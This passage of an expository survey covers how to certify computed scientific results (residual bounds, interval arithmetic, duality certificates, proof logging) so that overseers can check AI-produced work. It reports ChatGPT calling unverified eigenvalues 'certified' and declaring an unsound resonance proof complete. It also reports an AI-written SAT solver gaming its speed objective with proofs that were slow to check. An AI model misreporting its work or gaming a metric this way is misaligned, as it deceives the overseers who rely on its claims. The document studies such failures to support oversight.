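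Mortimer, Zambrano and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding many-body properties under partial information and finite measurement statistics*, show how to turn sampling error into a statistical certificate. If an experimenter measures K properties, each ranging from −1 to 1, and repeats each measurement N times, then all K averages are within

√(2 ln(2K/δ)/N)

of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 properties, 10,000 repetitions each and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.045. They then add these intervals to a semidefinite search, which can bound properties that nobody measured. The formula requires independent measurements. Variational Monte Carlo usually draws each sample by changing the previous one, so its users can't apply the formula directly.

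Density functional theory (DFT) provides no bound in either direction. It replaces part of the electrons' energy with an approximate formula, so its result is not the average energy of a trial state under the true Hamiltonian. A lower DFT energy may be closer to the true energy or further from it. For this reason, the proofs about CHGNet discussed earlier had to assume a limit on DFT's error. Much of computational chemistry and materials science relies on DFT, so the variational principle covers less of those fields than its generality might suggest.

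### What would settle the question

Wang and colleagues' bounds on correlations show that certificates can go beyond the energy, but it is still unknown whether they can reach the properties that physicists disagree about. For the Hubbard model, the best test would be to compute upper and lower bounds on how strongly distant pairs of electrons are correlated, using exact arithmetic on a series of growing grids. If the lower bound stayed clearly above zero as the grids grew, it would be strong evidence that the model superconducts, and anyone could check the bounds. If the intervals kept widening to include zero, certified energies would still be useful for comparing methods but would not show whether the model superconducts.

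The ordinary square grid of spins would be a good place to start, because physicists already expect a particular answer. Quantum Monte Carlo puts the longest-distance correlation on the 12 × 12 grid at about 0.041, and the certified interval there only just includes zero. A better choice of spin products might exclude zero.

Researchers could also measure how often a state with a good energy has other properties wrong. They could ask AI systems to minimise the energy of models small enough to solve exactly, and compare the magnetic order and pairing in the resulting states with the exact values. If states within 0.1% of the right energy nearly always had the right order, an overseer could treat a certified energy as good evidence about the state's other properties. The results would probably differ between models. Mortimer and colleagues note that no efficient procedure can be expected to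 certify every property of every quantum system, so physicists will have to establish what a good energy implies for one class of models at a time.

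## Residuals: when a small one means a small error

Engineers who calculate how air flows past a wing solve an equation rather than minimise an energy, so the variational principle gives them no bound. They can still check an approximate solution by putting it into the equation. What is left over is the residual, which anyone can compute without knowing the true solution. An exact solution has a residual of zero, but whether a small residual means a small error depends on the equation.

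### The stability constant

Suppose a program has to solve

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

and returns x = 2, y = 0. The first equation holds exactly and the second is off by only 0.0001. But the true solution is x = 1, y = 1. The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, so points far from the crossing still come close to satisfying both.

To get from the residual to the error, write the problem as Au = f. Here u is the unknown, f is the given data, and A is the operation that the equation applies to u, such as multiplying by a matrix or taking derivatives. An approximation v has residual r = f − Av. Since f = Au, it follows for a linear problem that r = A(u − v), and therefore u − v = A⁻¹r. This gives

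‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ × ‖r‖,

where ‖ ‖ means size and ‖A⁻¹‖ is the most that the inverse of A can enlarge anything. This factor is the stability constant. For the two equations above it is about 20,000, so a residual of 0.0001 allows an error of up to 2. The actual error, measured as the distance between (2, 0) and (1, 1), is 1.41.

The constant belongs to the equation, so it is the same whoever produced the approximation. It can also be small. Take the equation −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends, which describes how far a stretched string sags under a load f. If v is also zero at both ends, the error u − v is a sum of the waves sin(πx), sin(2πx), sin(3πx) and so on. Applying −d²/dx² multiplies these waves by π², 4π², 9π² and so on, so each wave is at least π² times larger in the residual than in the error. The mean square of such a sum is the sum of the mean squares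 of its waves. Measured by root mean square, then,

error ≤ residual/π².

For example, with a constant load of f = 1, the exact solution is x(1 − x)/2. The approximation (4/π³) sin(πx) has a residual of 0.435, so its error is at most 0.044. This bound is about thirteen times larger than the actual error, 0.0035, because it allows for an error in the first wave and this approximation has none.

A checker has to examine the boundary values as well as the residual. Adding 1 to the exact solution leaves its second derivative unchanged, so the residual is still zero although the answer is wrong by 1 everywhere.

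### Equations that amplify errors

Many equations describe how something changes over time, in the form u′ = g(u). An approximation v satisfies v′ = g(v) + r instead, where r is the residual. Suppose r is never larger than δ, and the gap between two solutions never grows faster than μ times its size. If v starts from the right value, then a bound proved by Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, simplifies to

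error at time t ≤ δ(e^(μt) − 1)/μ.

With a growth rate μ of 1, a time of 20 and a residual of 10⁻⁶, the error can be as large as 485. If μ is −1, so that solutions approach each other, the error for the same residual is at most 10⁻⁶.

For u′ = u with a constant residual of 10⁻⁶, the error does reach 485. But the solution grows just as fast, so if it started at 1, that error is only about a millionth of its final value. In chaotic systems such as the weather, the error can become large relative to the solution, because nearby states separate exponentially while temperature and wind stay within a limited range.

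Suppose that small errors in a weather simulation double every two days. After 20 doublings, or 40 days, an error of one part in a million has grown as large as the quantities being simulated. From then on, the bound is too loose to rule out any plausible weather. Making the residual a thousand times smaller would extend the useful period by only about 20 days. Errors in the measurements of today's weather grow in the same way, and a certificate for the calculation cannot reduce them. A residual could therefore certify a simulation over a short period from a stated starting point, but not a forecast for a particular day months ahead.

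Even in a chaotic system, a small residual r means that the simulation exactly solves a slightly different equation, v′ = g(v) + r. If meteorologists are unsure of the heating from clouds by more than the size of r, a smaller residual would not make the simulation a better guide to the real atmosphere. Someone interested in average rainfall over 30 years would want to know how much that average changes when the equation changes slightly, which the bound on individual days doesn't measure.

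### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) approximates the solution of a differential equation. It takes a position and a time and returns, for example, the temperature there. A training program picks many points, computes the residual at each one, and adjusts the network to make the average squared residual small. It usually adds a penalty for mismatches with the boundary and starting values. The method needs no solved examples and, unlike standard methods, doesn't divide a complicated shape into a mesh of small pieces.

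A small residual at the chosen points doesn't limit the residual between them. Take the string with no load, so that the true solution is zero everywhere, and suppose the program checks the residual at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

v = x(1 − x)/4 + (1 − cos(20πx))/(800π²)

is zero at both ends and has a residual of size sin²(10πx), which is zero at all eleven points. The training score is perfect, but at the midpoint v is 0.0625.

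Using more points doesn't remove the problem. Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, prove that for any finite set of sample points, adding a smooth bump can change the solution elsewhere by any amount without affecting the score. They acknowledge that a particular network may be unable to produce that bump, but the guarantee then has to come from a proven limit on what the network can do. For example, if the residual can change by at most 31.5 per unit of distance, it can't exceed about 1.6 between two points 0.1 apart where it is zero. In the string example this limit holds, and the largest residual is 1.

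Anwer and colleagues instead have the network supply values on a mesh, with straight-line interpolation between them, and compute the residual from the mesh's own equations. This makes a certificate possible, but PINNs were attractive partly because they needed no mesh. For a single linear problem, fully correcting the network's answer gives the standard mesh solution, so they claim no advantage over solving the problem directly. They expect the network to be more useful for solving many related problems. Their method also needs a bound on the difference between the mesh solution and the true one, and they show how to compute every part of that bound for only one class of one-dimensional equations.

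### Interval arithmetic

A checker can use interval arithmetic to bound the residual between sample points. This method replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. Adding [1, 2] to [3, 5] gives [4, 7], which contains every possible sum. The computer rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so rounding errors can't invalidate the result.

To bound x(1 − x) for all x from 0 to 1, the checker could multiply [0, 1] by [0, 1] and conclude that the value is at most 1. The true maximum is 0.25. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of x as unrelated, as if x could be 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Dividing the range into ten pieces lowers the bound to 0.30. On the piece from 0.4 to 0.5, the product is [0.4, 0.5] × [0.5, 0.6] = [0.20, 0.30], and no other piece has a higher upper limit. With 100 pieces, the bound falls to 0.255.

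The same procedure would have exposed the false solution for the string, since the pieces between the sample points contain residuals of up to 1. But the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of dimensions. A hundred pieces in each direction makes 10,000 in two dimensions, and 100 million in three dimensions plus time.

### How tight the certified bounds are

Two years ago there were few such error bounds for nonlinear equations. In *Exact and approximate error bounds for physics-informed neural networks*, Chantada, Protopapas and colleagues (2024) derived an exact bound for equations with no term more complicated than u², but it held only when the residual and the time span were small enough. For other nonlinear equations they gave an approximate bound, which could be smaller than the true error.

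*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) combines a stability constant for the equation with a residual bound that verification software has established over the whole region. One test is Poisson's equation on a square, a two-dimensional version of the string problem. The software certified that the residual was at most 0.0321 everywhere inside and that the boundary error was at most 0.0000174. For this problem, the error anywhere is at most the boundary error plus one eighth of the largest residual. This gives an error bound of 0.00403, and the measured error was 0.00180.

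That is a good result, but the software took 45 minutes to certify the residual for an equation whose exact solution fits on one line. The bound is also about 8% of the solution's highest value, which might be too loose for an engineer. In tests on four other equations involving space, the tightest bounds were 1.3 to 1.9 times the measured error. The bounds were much looser for the Van der Pol equation, which describes an electrical oscillator. They became looser still as the researchers increased the equation's stiffness, a measure of how sharply it switches between slow and fast motion.

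In *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) bound the error from above and below without using information about how the network works. They treat linear equations for steady states and for diffusion over time. In the simplest steady problems, such as heat flow, the stability constant is 1 divided by the lowest conductivity of the material, so anyone can read it off the equation. Ernst et al. assume that the approximation matches the boundary values exactly, which ordinary PINNs do only roughly.

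Ernst and colleagues' measure of the residual requires solving a second equation. To avoid working on a complicated shape, they solve this equation on a simple box around the shape for the upper bound and on a simple region inside the shape for the lower bound. For a heat-like problem on a map of Arkansas, each bound took about two seconds to compute, while training the network took two hours. But even bounds computed on the exact map were off from the true error by a factor of about 70, which they attribute to the constants.

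The theory behind these bounds is rigorous, but the program solves the second equation only approximately. In a test with a different shape, the upper bound from the coarsest grid was up to 20% below a reference value from a very fine grid. The shortfall disappeared on the finest grid. The printed number is a conditional certificate until someone also bounds the error in solving the second equation.

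Huseynov and colleagues also give lower and upper bounds on the error for equations that involve only time. A lower bound can be useful to an overseer because it proves that an answer is wrong by at least that amount. In one test, where the solution spirals outwards, the error was 0.0386 and the certified bounds were 0.0330 and 0.0601. An older method gave an upper bound of 22.7. It used a growth rate that counted the system's rotation, although rotation does not move neighbouring points apart.

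Huseynov and colleagues require both the exact and the approximate solution to stay in a region where the growth rate is known. They also distinguish fully rigorous bounds from "conditionally rigorous" ones, in which some quantities come from sampled data. The table compares upper bounds from their tests with those of Mukherjee and colleagues.

| Problem | Source | Measured error | Certified upper bound | Ratio |
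|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward spiral | Huseynov and colleagues | 0.0386 | 0.0601 | 1.6 |
| Wave on a string | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.000251 | 0.000465 | 1.9 |
| Poisson's equation on a square | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00180 | 0.00403 | 2.2 |
| Van der Pol, least stiff | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.000311 | 0.0169 | 54 |
| Van der Pol, most stiff | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.00122 | 0.232 | 190 |
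| Stiff system of 96 variables | Huseynov and colleagues | 0.0000000119 | 0.0000651 | 5,500 |

A bound can be useful even when the ratio is high. The bound for the 96-variable system is 5,500 times the error but still below one ten-thousandth, which would be small enough for many purposes. But these are all textbook problems, so they don't show what the ratio would be for a simulation of a real aircraft or reactor.

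### Eigenvalues and non-normal problems

Engineers compute eigenvalues to find the frequencies at which a bridge vibrates, and physicists compute them to find energy levels. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix A if Ax = λx for some non-zero vector x. For a trial value λ and a trial vector x of length 1, the residual is the length of Ax − λx.

If the matrix is symmetric, meaning that it is unchanged when its rows and columns swap places, a residual of 10⁻⁶ guarantees an eigenvalue within 10⁻⁶ of λ. The vector x is a combination of perpendicular eigenvectors, so the squared residual is a weighted average of the squared distances from λ to the eigenvalues. An average can't be smaller than its smallest term, so at least one eigenvalue is no further from λ than the residual. The stability constant is always 1, so nobody has to calculate it. The guarantee doesn't identify which eigenvalue is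 nearby, so the ground-state certificate in the previous section also needed a bound on the second energy level.

Now take the matrix with rows (0, 10⁶) and (0, 0). Multiplying it by the vector (1, 10⁻⁶) gives (1, 0). With a trial value of 1, the residual is

(1, 0) − (1, 10⁻⁶) = (0, −10⁻⁶),

which again has length 10⁻⁶. But the only eigenvalue of this matrix is 0, so the trial value is wrong by 1.

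The trial value is exact for a slightly different matrix. Changing the bottom-left entry from 0 to 10⁻⁶ gives the eigenvalues 1 and −1. A non-normal matrix, which is one without a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other, can have eigenvalues that are extremely sensitive to small changes in its entries.

### Colbrook's resonance problem

After the hydrogen eigenvalue, Marletta gave Colbrook a non-normal problem that he remembered as "an utter beast to compute". It concerned a pair of resonances. A resonance is a state that lasts for a while and then decays, and it is described by a complex number whose real part gives its energy and whose imaginary part gives its decay rate. A standard transformation turns resonances into eigenvalues of a highly non-normal problem. In 2014 Marletta and four colleagues had proved that both resonances exist, but had computed them to only two digits,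 too few to tell them apart.

Colbrook asked ChatGPT for ten digits with a proof. After 75 minutes it returned about 16 digits for each resonance and labelled them candidates without a certificate. The digits were correct, but proving them took many more hours of computing.

The first attempts used a method called shooting. The program starts at one end of the interval with the correct boundary condition, follows the solution to the other end in small steps, and tests the condition there. In interval arithmetic, each step starts with the uncertainty from the previous one, and this equation amplifies some of it. The intervals also widen through *wrapping*. If a program encloses a square in an upright box, turns the box by 45 degrees and encloses it in a new upright box, the new box is 1.41 times as wide. After 20 turns the box is 1,024 times as wide, although the square has not grown.

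ChatGPT tried several remedies. It changed the variables to remove some of the growth, then worked inwards from both ends and compared the results in the middle. It also tracked only the ratio of the solution's slope to its height, since the boundary conditions depend on this ratio, not the solution's size. Each change helped with one difficulty, but the intervals still became too wide. Colbrook reports that ChatGPT kept predicting that its next change would complete the proof.

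He then asked whether higher precision would help. ChatGPT repeated one calculation with 900 binary digits instead of 360, which reduced the rounding errors from about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ to 10⁻²⁶⁷. The calculation failed at the same point, where the uncertainty in one variable was still 21.1635544598. Almost all of that uncertainty came from carrying intervals through an unstable calculation, and extra digits can't reduce it. Somebody who judged the work by its number of digits would have missed the problem.

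The successful method divided the interval into 4,000 short steps and treated the ratios at all 4,001 points, together with the resonance itself, as unknowns, instead of following the solution from one end to the other. Each step gives one equation linking neighbouring points, and the two boundary conditions supply two more, giving 4,002 equations for 4,002 unknowns. Each equation covers only one short step, so its uncertainty is small.

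A test named after Rudolf Krawczyk can then prove that these equations have a solution near the computed one. A simple example with one unknown is x² = 2. Take the rule

g(x) = x − (x² − 2)/3,

which leaves x unchanged only if x² = 2. This rule sends every number between 1.4 and 1.5 to a number between 1.413 and 1.417. A continuous rule that maps an interval into itself must leave some point in it unchanged, so there is a solution between 1.413 and 1.417. The resonance program applied a similar test to a region with 4,002 dimensions, and the test succeeded for both resonances.

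### Errors in the AI's certificates

ChatGPT said the proof was complete, but the proof had a gap. The program cut the problem off at a finite distance, while the real problem extends to infinity. ChatGPT had written a separate checker to show that the missing tail made no difference, but it was unsound.

The tail would shift all the unknowns slightly, and the proof required each shift to fit within that unknown's own permitted range. ChatGPT's checker compared only the largest shift with the largest permitted range. Suppose two unknowns shift by 3 and 1, and their permitted ranges are 2 and 4. The largest shift, 3, is below the largest range, 4, so the checker would accept these shifts, even though the first unknown's shift of 3 exceeds its range of 2.

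Colbrook found the mistake when he audited the code. He put the uncertainty from the tail directly into the last equation and tested every unknown separately. The corrected program succeeded, with the largest movement at about 65% of its permitted range. It placed each resonance within 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its computed value. The two resonances are about 0.00013 apart, so this also proved that they are distinct.

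The error had not affected the ten digits Colbrook asked for. An overseer who compared the AI's answer with the correct one would have found nothing wrong, even though the AI's checker could have accepted a false claim on another problem.

Something similar had happened before the resonance problem, when Colbrook asked whether the modified hydrogen problem has finitely many negative eigenvalues and requested up to ten of them. ChatGPT replied that there were exactly eleven and listed the first ten, with a supposed proof that each was accurate to within 5 × 10⁻¹². When Colbrook asked for the eleventh, ChatGPT called it "certified" too. Its program had used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which can approximate eigenvalues without guaranteeing bounds on them. A later program using interval arithmetic confirmed all eleven. Colbrook also found a shorter proof that there are eleven, which ChatGPT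 had missed.

Colbrook concludes that reproducibility is too weak a standard. Anyone who reran the original program would have obtained the same digits but no proof. They needed to know whether the program searched for an answer or certified one, and ChatGPT's description got this wrong.

This case gives mixed support to the view that overseers can ignore the producer. The final certificate does not depend on trusting ChatGPT, and it settles a question that specialists had found very hard. But the checker was written for this one problem, and it took an expert in computing eigenvalues to see that the checker was unsound. A checker for greatest common divisors needs such scrutiny only once, while a new checker for each difficult equation could need its own audit.

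### How widely stability constants can be computed

Mukherjee and colleagues list sharper stability constants as an open problem, and Ernst and colleagues leave nonlinear equations to future work. A known constant can be large because the problem is sensitive or because the proof is crude. Researchers could find out which by searching for the small residual that changes the solution most. If a residual of 10⁻⁶ changes the solution of a linear problem by 400, the stability constant is at least 400 million, and no proof can establish a smaller one. An AI system could carry out this search, and others could check the example it found. Together with a proven upper limit, the example would give a range that contains the constant.

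The most informative test would be to do this for simulations that scientists run, such as the 72 cases that outside scientists supplied to test Yang's Judge Agent. For each case, researchers could record the lower and upper limits on the constant, the resulting error bound and how much computation the bound took. If most of the bounds were small enough for the scientists' purposes, overseers could reasonably require a bound with every AI-run simulation of that kind. If many constants were truly large, the scientists would have to ask for a less sensitive quantity, such as an average over time instead of the state at one moment. A wide gap between the lower and upper limits would mean that the obstacle is missing mathematics, which AI systems may be able to supply.

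Researchers could also test whether formal proof can replace Colbrook's audit. They could ask an AI system to repeat the resonance calculation and prove in Lean that its checker is sound, including the treatment of the tail. Comparing the largest values is not sufficient, so an attempt to prove that it is would have failed. A person would still have to confirm that the Lean file described the right resonance problem, but would no longer have to search the checker's code for such mistakes.

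## Duality gaps: proving that no better answer exists

Many scientific problems involve finding the best of a huge number of choices, such as how to pair kidney donors with patients or which amino acids to use in a new protein. Anyone can confirm that a proposed choice is allowed and work out its value. Confirming that nothing better exists is harder. Certificates can prove this for many kinds of problem, but while some take seconds to check, others are large enough to fill a hard disk.

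### Linear programmes

Suppose a laboratory can process x batches of one kind of sample, which yield 3 useful measurements each, and y batches of another, which yield 2 each. It wants to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

x + y ≤ 4 (days of staff time)
x + 3y ≤ 6 (units of reagent)
x ≤ 3 (batches of the first kind in stock)

with x and y non-negative. Part-batches are allowed for now. The plan x = 3, y = 1 meets all three constraints and yields 11 measurements. To prove that no plan yields more, double the first constraint and add the third:

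2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The certificate is the list of multipliers (2, 0, 1), one for each constraint. Other multipliers can give a weaker limit. For example, (3, 0, 0) gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and since y is never negative, 3x + 2y is at most 12 too. This limit is valid, but it leaves a *duality gap* of 1 between the plan's value and the limit. Someone with only this certificate would know that the plan was within 1 of the best possible value, but not whether it was the best.

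In general, multipliers a, b and c prove a limit if none is negative, a + b + c is at least 3 and a + 3b is at least 2. Then

3x + 2y ≤ (a + b + c)x + (a + 3b)y = a(x + y) + b(x + 3y) + cx ≤ 4a + 6b + 3c.

Finding the multipliers that give the lowest limit is another linear programme, called the dual. The chain above shows that every valid set of multipliers gives a limit at least as high as the value of every allowed plan. This is called *weak duality*. *Strong duality* means that if a linear programme has a best solution, some valid set of multipliers gives a limit equal to that solution's value, so the gap can be closed.

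These certificates contain one number per constraint. Standard methods find them along with the solution, and a checker needs only one pass through the coefficients. Small errors in the multipliers do little harm. A first multiplier of 2.01 instead of 2 would still prove a limit of 11.04. The solver in *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) relies on this to save time. It computes multipliers in fast, rounded arithmetic, sets any slightly negative ones to zero, and rounds the resulting constraint in the safe direction. The semidefinite bounds on quantum energies come from a similar duality.

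### What changes with whole numbers

Many decisions can't be split into fractions. Suppose three clients of the dating service are all compatible with one another, and each can go on one date. Let x, y and z be 1 if the first and second, second and third, or first and third clients go out together, and 0 otherwise. Each client gives one constraint:

x + z ≤ 1, x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1.

Adding the three inequalities and halving the result proves that x + y + z is at most 1.5. But only one date is possible, so the gap is 0.5. No choice of multipliers can close it, because any limit proved this way must also allow the meaningless solution in which each pair goes on half a date, for a total of 1.5.

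In this case, rounding down closes the gap. The number of dates is a whole number, so if it is at most 1.5, it is at most 1. Edmonds's labels for matchings include the same rounding step, which is why matchings always have short certificates.

Other problems need a search through cases. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, give an example with three constraints:

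2x + 3y ≥ 1, 3x − 4y ≤ 2, −x + 6y ≤ 3.

The fractions x = 0, y = 1/3 satisfy all three, but no whole numbers do. The proof splits the possibilities into cases:

- If x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, then 2x + 3y is at most 0, which breaks the first constraint.
- If x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1, then −x + 6y is at least 6, which breaks the third.
- If x ≥ 1, the second constraint gives y ≥ 1/4, so y is at least 1. But adding the second constraint to three times the third gives 14y ≤ 11, so y is less than 1.

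Three cases were enough here, but each new split can double the number of cases. Thirty splits in a row could produce a billion.

A better kind of certificate might avoid this for some problems, but probably not for all. The reason comes from 3-SAT, the switch-setting problem described earlier, which can be written as an integer programme that maximises the number of conditions met. If the best setting meets 399 of 400 conditions, a certificate of optimality proves that the list has no solution. If every integer programme had a certificate of optimality whose length and checking time grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size, every unsolvable 3-SAT list would have a short proof of its unsolvability.

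Computer scientists would express this as NP = coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP contains those in which every "no" has one. Most experts expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. Even if they differ, that only means that some problems lack short certificates, not that the problems people want to solve are among them.

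### Proof logging

Solvers for these problems make millions of deductions to reach an answer. In *proof logging*, the solver writes each deduction to a file, and a much smaller program replays the file to check that every step is valid.

The idea is most established for satisfiability (SAT) problems such as 3-SAT. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two switches, x and y, and four conditions:

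1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

The solver first logs "x is on". The checker tests this by assuming that x is off. Condition 1 then requires y to be on and condition 2 requires y to be off, so x must be on. The solver next logs a contradiction. With x on, condition 3 requires y to be on and condition 4 requires y to be off, so the list has no solution.

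In DRAT, the standard format for such logs, the solver writes down little more than each new conclusion, and the checker has to find the earlier conditions that justify it. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*, by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, reports that writing a DRAT log typically adds less than 10% to the solving time, and that checking it takes at most about ten times as long as solving. The main track of the annual SAT competition has required proofs for a decade. A later format, LRAT, lists the conditions that justify each conclusion, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes that checking with LRAT can even be faster than solving.

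Cheung and colleagues designed the VIPR format for integer programmes. A VIPR file is a list of constraints, each with a reason. The solver can add multiples of earlier constraints, round a limit, assume one side of a split, or combine the two sides once it has dealt with both. The examples above use these same steps, so someone can write a checker without knowing how modern solvers work.

However, solvers usually simplify a problem before they start, and some simplifications discard allowed solutions. For example, if two machines are identical, a solver might add the rule "use machine 2 only if machine 1 is also in use". This excludes some valid schedules, but swapping the machines in any of them gives an equally good schedule that obeys the rule. VIPR can't check this step, because it accepts only deductions that hold for every allowed solution. *Certifying MIP-Based Presolve Reductions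 for 0–1 Integer Linear Programs* (Hoen, Oertel et al., 2024) points out that a VIPR certificate for the simplified problem is therefore valid only if the simplifications were correct.

Another format, VeriPB, can check such steps. The log records the swap and shows that it breaks no other constraint and doesn't make the result worse. VeriPB also works well for counting arguments because it uses inequalities between yes-or-no variables. To prove that ten people can't each have their own office when there are only nine, a solver adds up the constraints and gets the contradiction 10 ≤ 9. Arguments like this are difficult in formats that handle one either-or condition at a time. In *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs*, Gocht and Nordström (2022) found that for reasoning about odd and even totals, VeriPB proofs were orders of magnitude smaller and faster to check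 than DRAT proofs. *PBLean* (2026) presents a way to check VeriPB proofs inside Lean. VeriPB's main limitation is that it doesn't handle variables that can take any whole or fractional value, so Hoen and colleagues could certify simplifications only for yes-or-no problems.

### What the certificates cost

In 2017, Cheung and colleagues tested VIPR on 107 integer programmes. On the easier problems that their solver finished both with and without certificates, the average solving time rose from 23 to 48 seconds, partly because some of the solver's faster methods could not yet produce certificates. Checking took about 12 seconds. For 17 other problems, the certificate reached the 10-gigabyte size limit before the solver finished. Much of the data was unnecessary, and a clean-up program shrank one file from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that in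 a recent version of the same solver, the overhead of writing and checking certificates no longer exceeds the solving time.

VeriPB's overhead varies more. Koops and colleagues tested two solvers, RoundingSat and Sat4j, on problems from a 2024 competition. Three other papers cover harder kinds of optimisation, mostly versions of MaxSAT, which aims to meet as many conditions as possible: *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) and *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025). The figures are medians, except those for multi-objective MaxSAT, which are averages.

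| Solver or method | Source | Time added by logging | Checking time as a multiple of solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat4j, cutting planes | Koops and colleagues | 2.6% | 0.54 |
| RoundingSat | Koops and colleagues | 2.7% | 1.43 |
| Sat4j, resolution | Koops and colleagues | 9.7% | 1.33 |
| Hitting sets | *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations* | 10.7% | 5.9 |
| Multi-objective MaxSAT | *Certifying Pareto-Optimality* | 14–29% | about 10–30 |
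| Branch-and-bound MaxSAT | *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* | 19% | 43 |

Writing the log takes little time in every row, so most of the burden falls on the person checking it. The branch-and-bound paper calls a factor of 43 too high for practical use. The three MaxSAT papers did not try to make checking faster, but Koops and colleagues put a lot of work into it.

Some cases were far worse than the medians. The worst ratio for RoundingSat was 19, and one of its proofs was too large for a 100-gigabyte disk. For Sat4j's resolution method, the worst ratio was 338. That method records its conclusions without identifying the earlier constraints that justify them, so the checker has to search for those constraints. The cutting-planes version of the same solver includes explicit reasons, and its worst ratio was 3.8. Overseers could therefore save a lot of checking time by requiring AI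 systems to include such reasons in their proofs.

In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write specialised SAT solvers for each of 189 families of problems, at an average cost of $37 per solver. Nobody had to trust the nearly 500,000 lines of resulting code, because a formally verified checker confirmed each answer. A solver built from more than a hundred prototype specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

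On a score that combines speed with the number of problems solved, the specialists beat the best of four competition-winning solvers by an average factor of 12. When Green and colleagues included checking time for both sides, the factor fell to 5. In one family, a 917-fold advantage became a score 3.6 times worse than the older solver's, because the AI had found a way to quickly produce proofs that took a long time to check. Its objective was to minimise solving time, which did not include checking.

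### Bugs that certificates exposed

Checking has caught mistakes in widely used software. The hitting-set study found that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly reported an answer as optimal on four problems. It also found four wrong results from a version of SCIP designed to avoid rounding errors.

Philipp used AI agents to write checkers and prove them sound, then compared them with existing tools. This uncovered defects in five solvers. One of them, clasp, reported a solution with costs of 1 and 2 as the best, although another solution had costs of 1 and −2. Another, Sundance, ignored commands that withdrew some of the input, so its proof was valid but for a different problem from the one in the file. This is a small formulation error.

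Three existing proof checkers were also unsound. The widely used drat-trim read numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it treated switch 010 as switch 8. Given a list that required switch 8 to be on and switch 010 to be off, it reported a contradiction where there was none. Philipp's checkers rejected all the bad certificates. On large proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, the SAT checker matched the speed of the fastest unverified one, and with eight processor threads it took only 38% as long.

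A checker can reject a certificate even when the answer is right. *Climbing the SkyLadder* (2026) describes how an AI agent helped prove that every Kochen–Specker set in three dimensions has at least 25 directions. Such a set is a collection of directions in space which shows that quantum measurements can't simply reveal values fixed in advance. Lean rejected the agent's certificates twice. Both times, the search was sound, but the program that wrote the certificates had left something out.

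### Certifying an AI's reformulation

People often make an integer programme easier to solve by rewriting it, and AI agents can now do this too. But an agent might drop a constraint by mistake. The new problem would then be easier to solve and might appear to have a better answer. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, present a checker for such rewrites.

An RPX certificate proves that any allowed solution of either version can be converted into an allowed solution of the other that is at least as good. The two versions therefore have the same best value. They don't need to have the same solutions, so an agent can remove choices that would never help.

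Bai and colleagues illustrate this with goods that must pass through two links in a network. The quantity q can be 0, 1 or 2, and each unit earns 2. Opening the first link costs 1 and opening the second costs 2. If a and b are 1 when the links are open and 0 when they are closed, the task is to minimise

a + 2b − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b.

An agent notices that there is no point in opening only one link, and replaces a and b with a single decision z:

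3z − 2q, subject to q ≤ 2z.

To convert an old solution into a new one, we keep q and set z to 0 if q is 0 and to 1 otherwise. If q is at least 1, the old constraints give a ≥ 1/2 and b ≥ 1/2, so both links must be open and the cost is unchanged. If q is 0, the new solution opens nothing, which can't cost more. To convert back, we set a and b equal to z.

The checker uses the two versions to work out every condition that such a conversion must satisfy, including each constraint, each whole-number requirement and the comparison of costs. The certificate has to justify each condition using exact arithmetic, rounding and division into cases. RPX also has six built-in rules for common conversions, which can make certificates much smaller. In a test with six independent choices, one of these rules reduced the certificate from 10 megabytes to 3 kilobytes.

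Bai and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite all 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection, MIPLIB 2017. RPX accepted a certificate for every rewrite. The median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest took 57.8 seconds. The largest certificate was 1.06 gigabytes. In one case, the agent reduced the number of non-zero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and RPX checked the change in 10 seconds. In a separate test, RPX rejected all 12,544 deliberately faulty certificates.

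These times exclude producing the certificates, which Bai and colleagues prepared after choosing the rewrites. Having an AI do the whole job by itself remains future work. Nobody has formally verified the checker, and some correct rewrites may need rules that it lacks. RPX also compares exact models, but ordinary solvers tolerate small rounding errors, so they might treat the two versions differently.

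RPX doesn't find the best value either. Proving that a plan is optimal would still require a certificate for the rewritten problem, perhaps in VIPR format. Together, the two certificates would cover the original problem, including simplifications that VIPR alone can't check.

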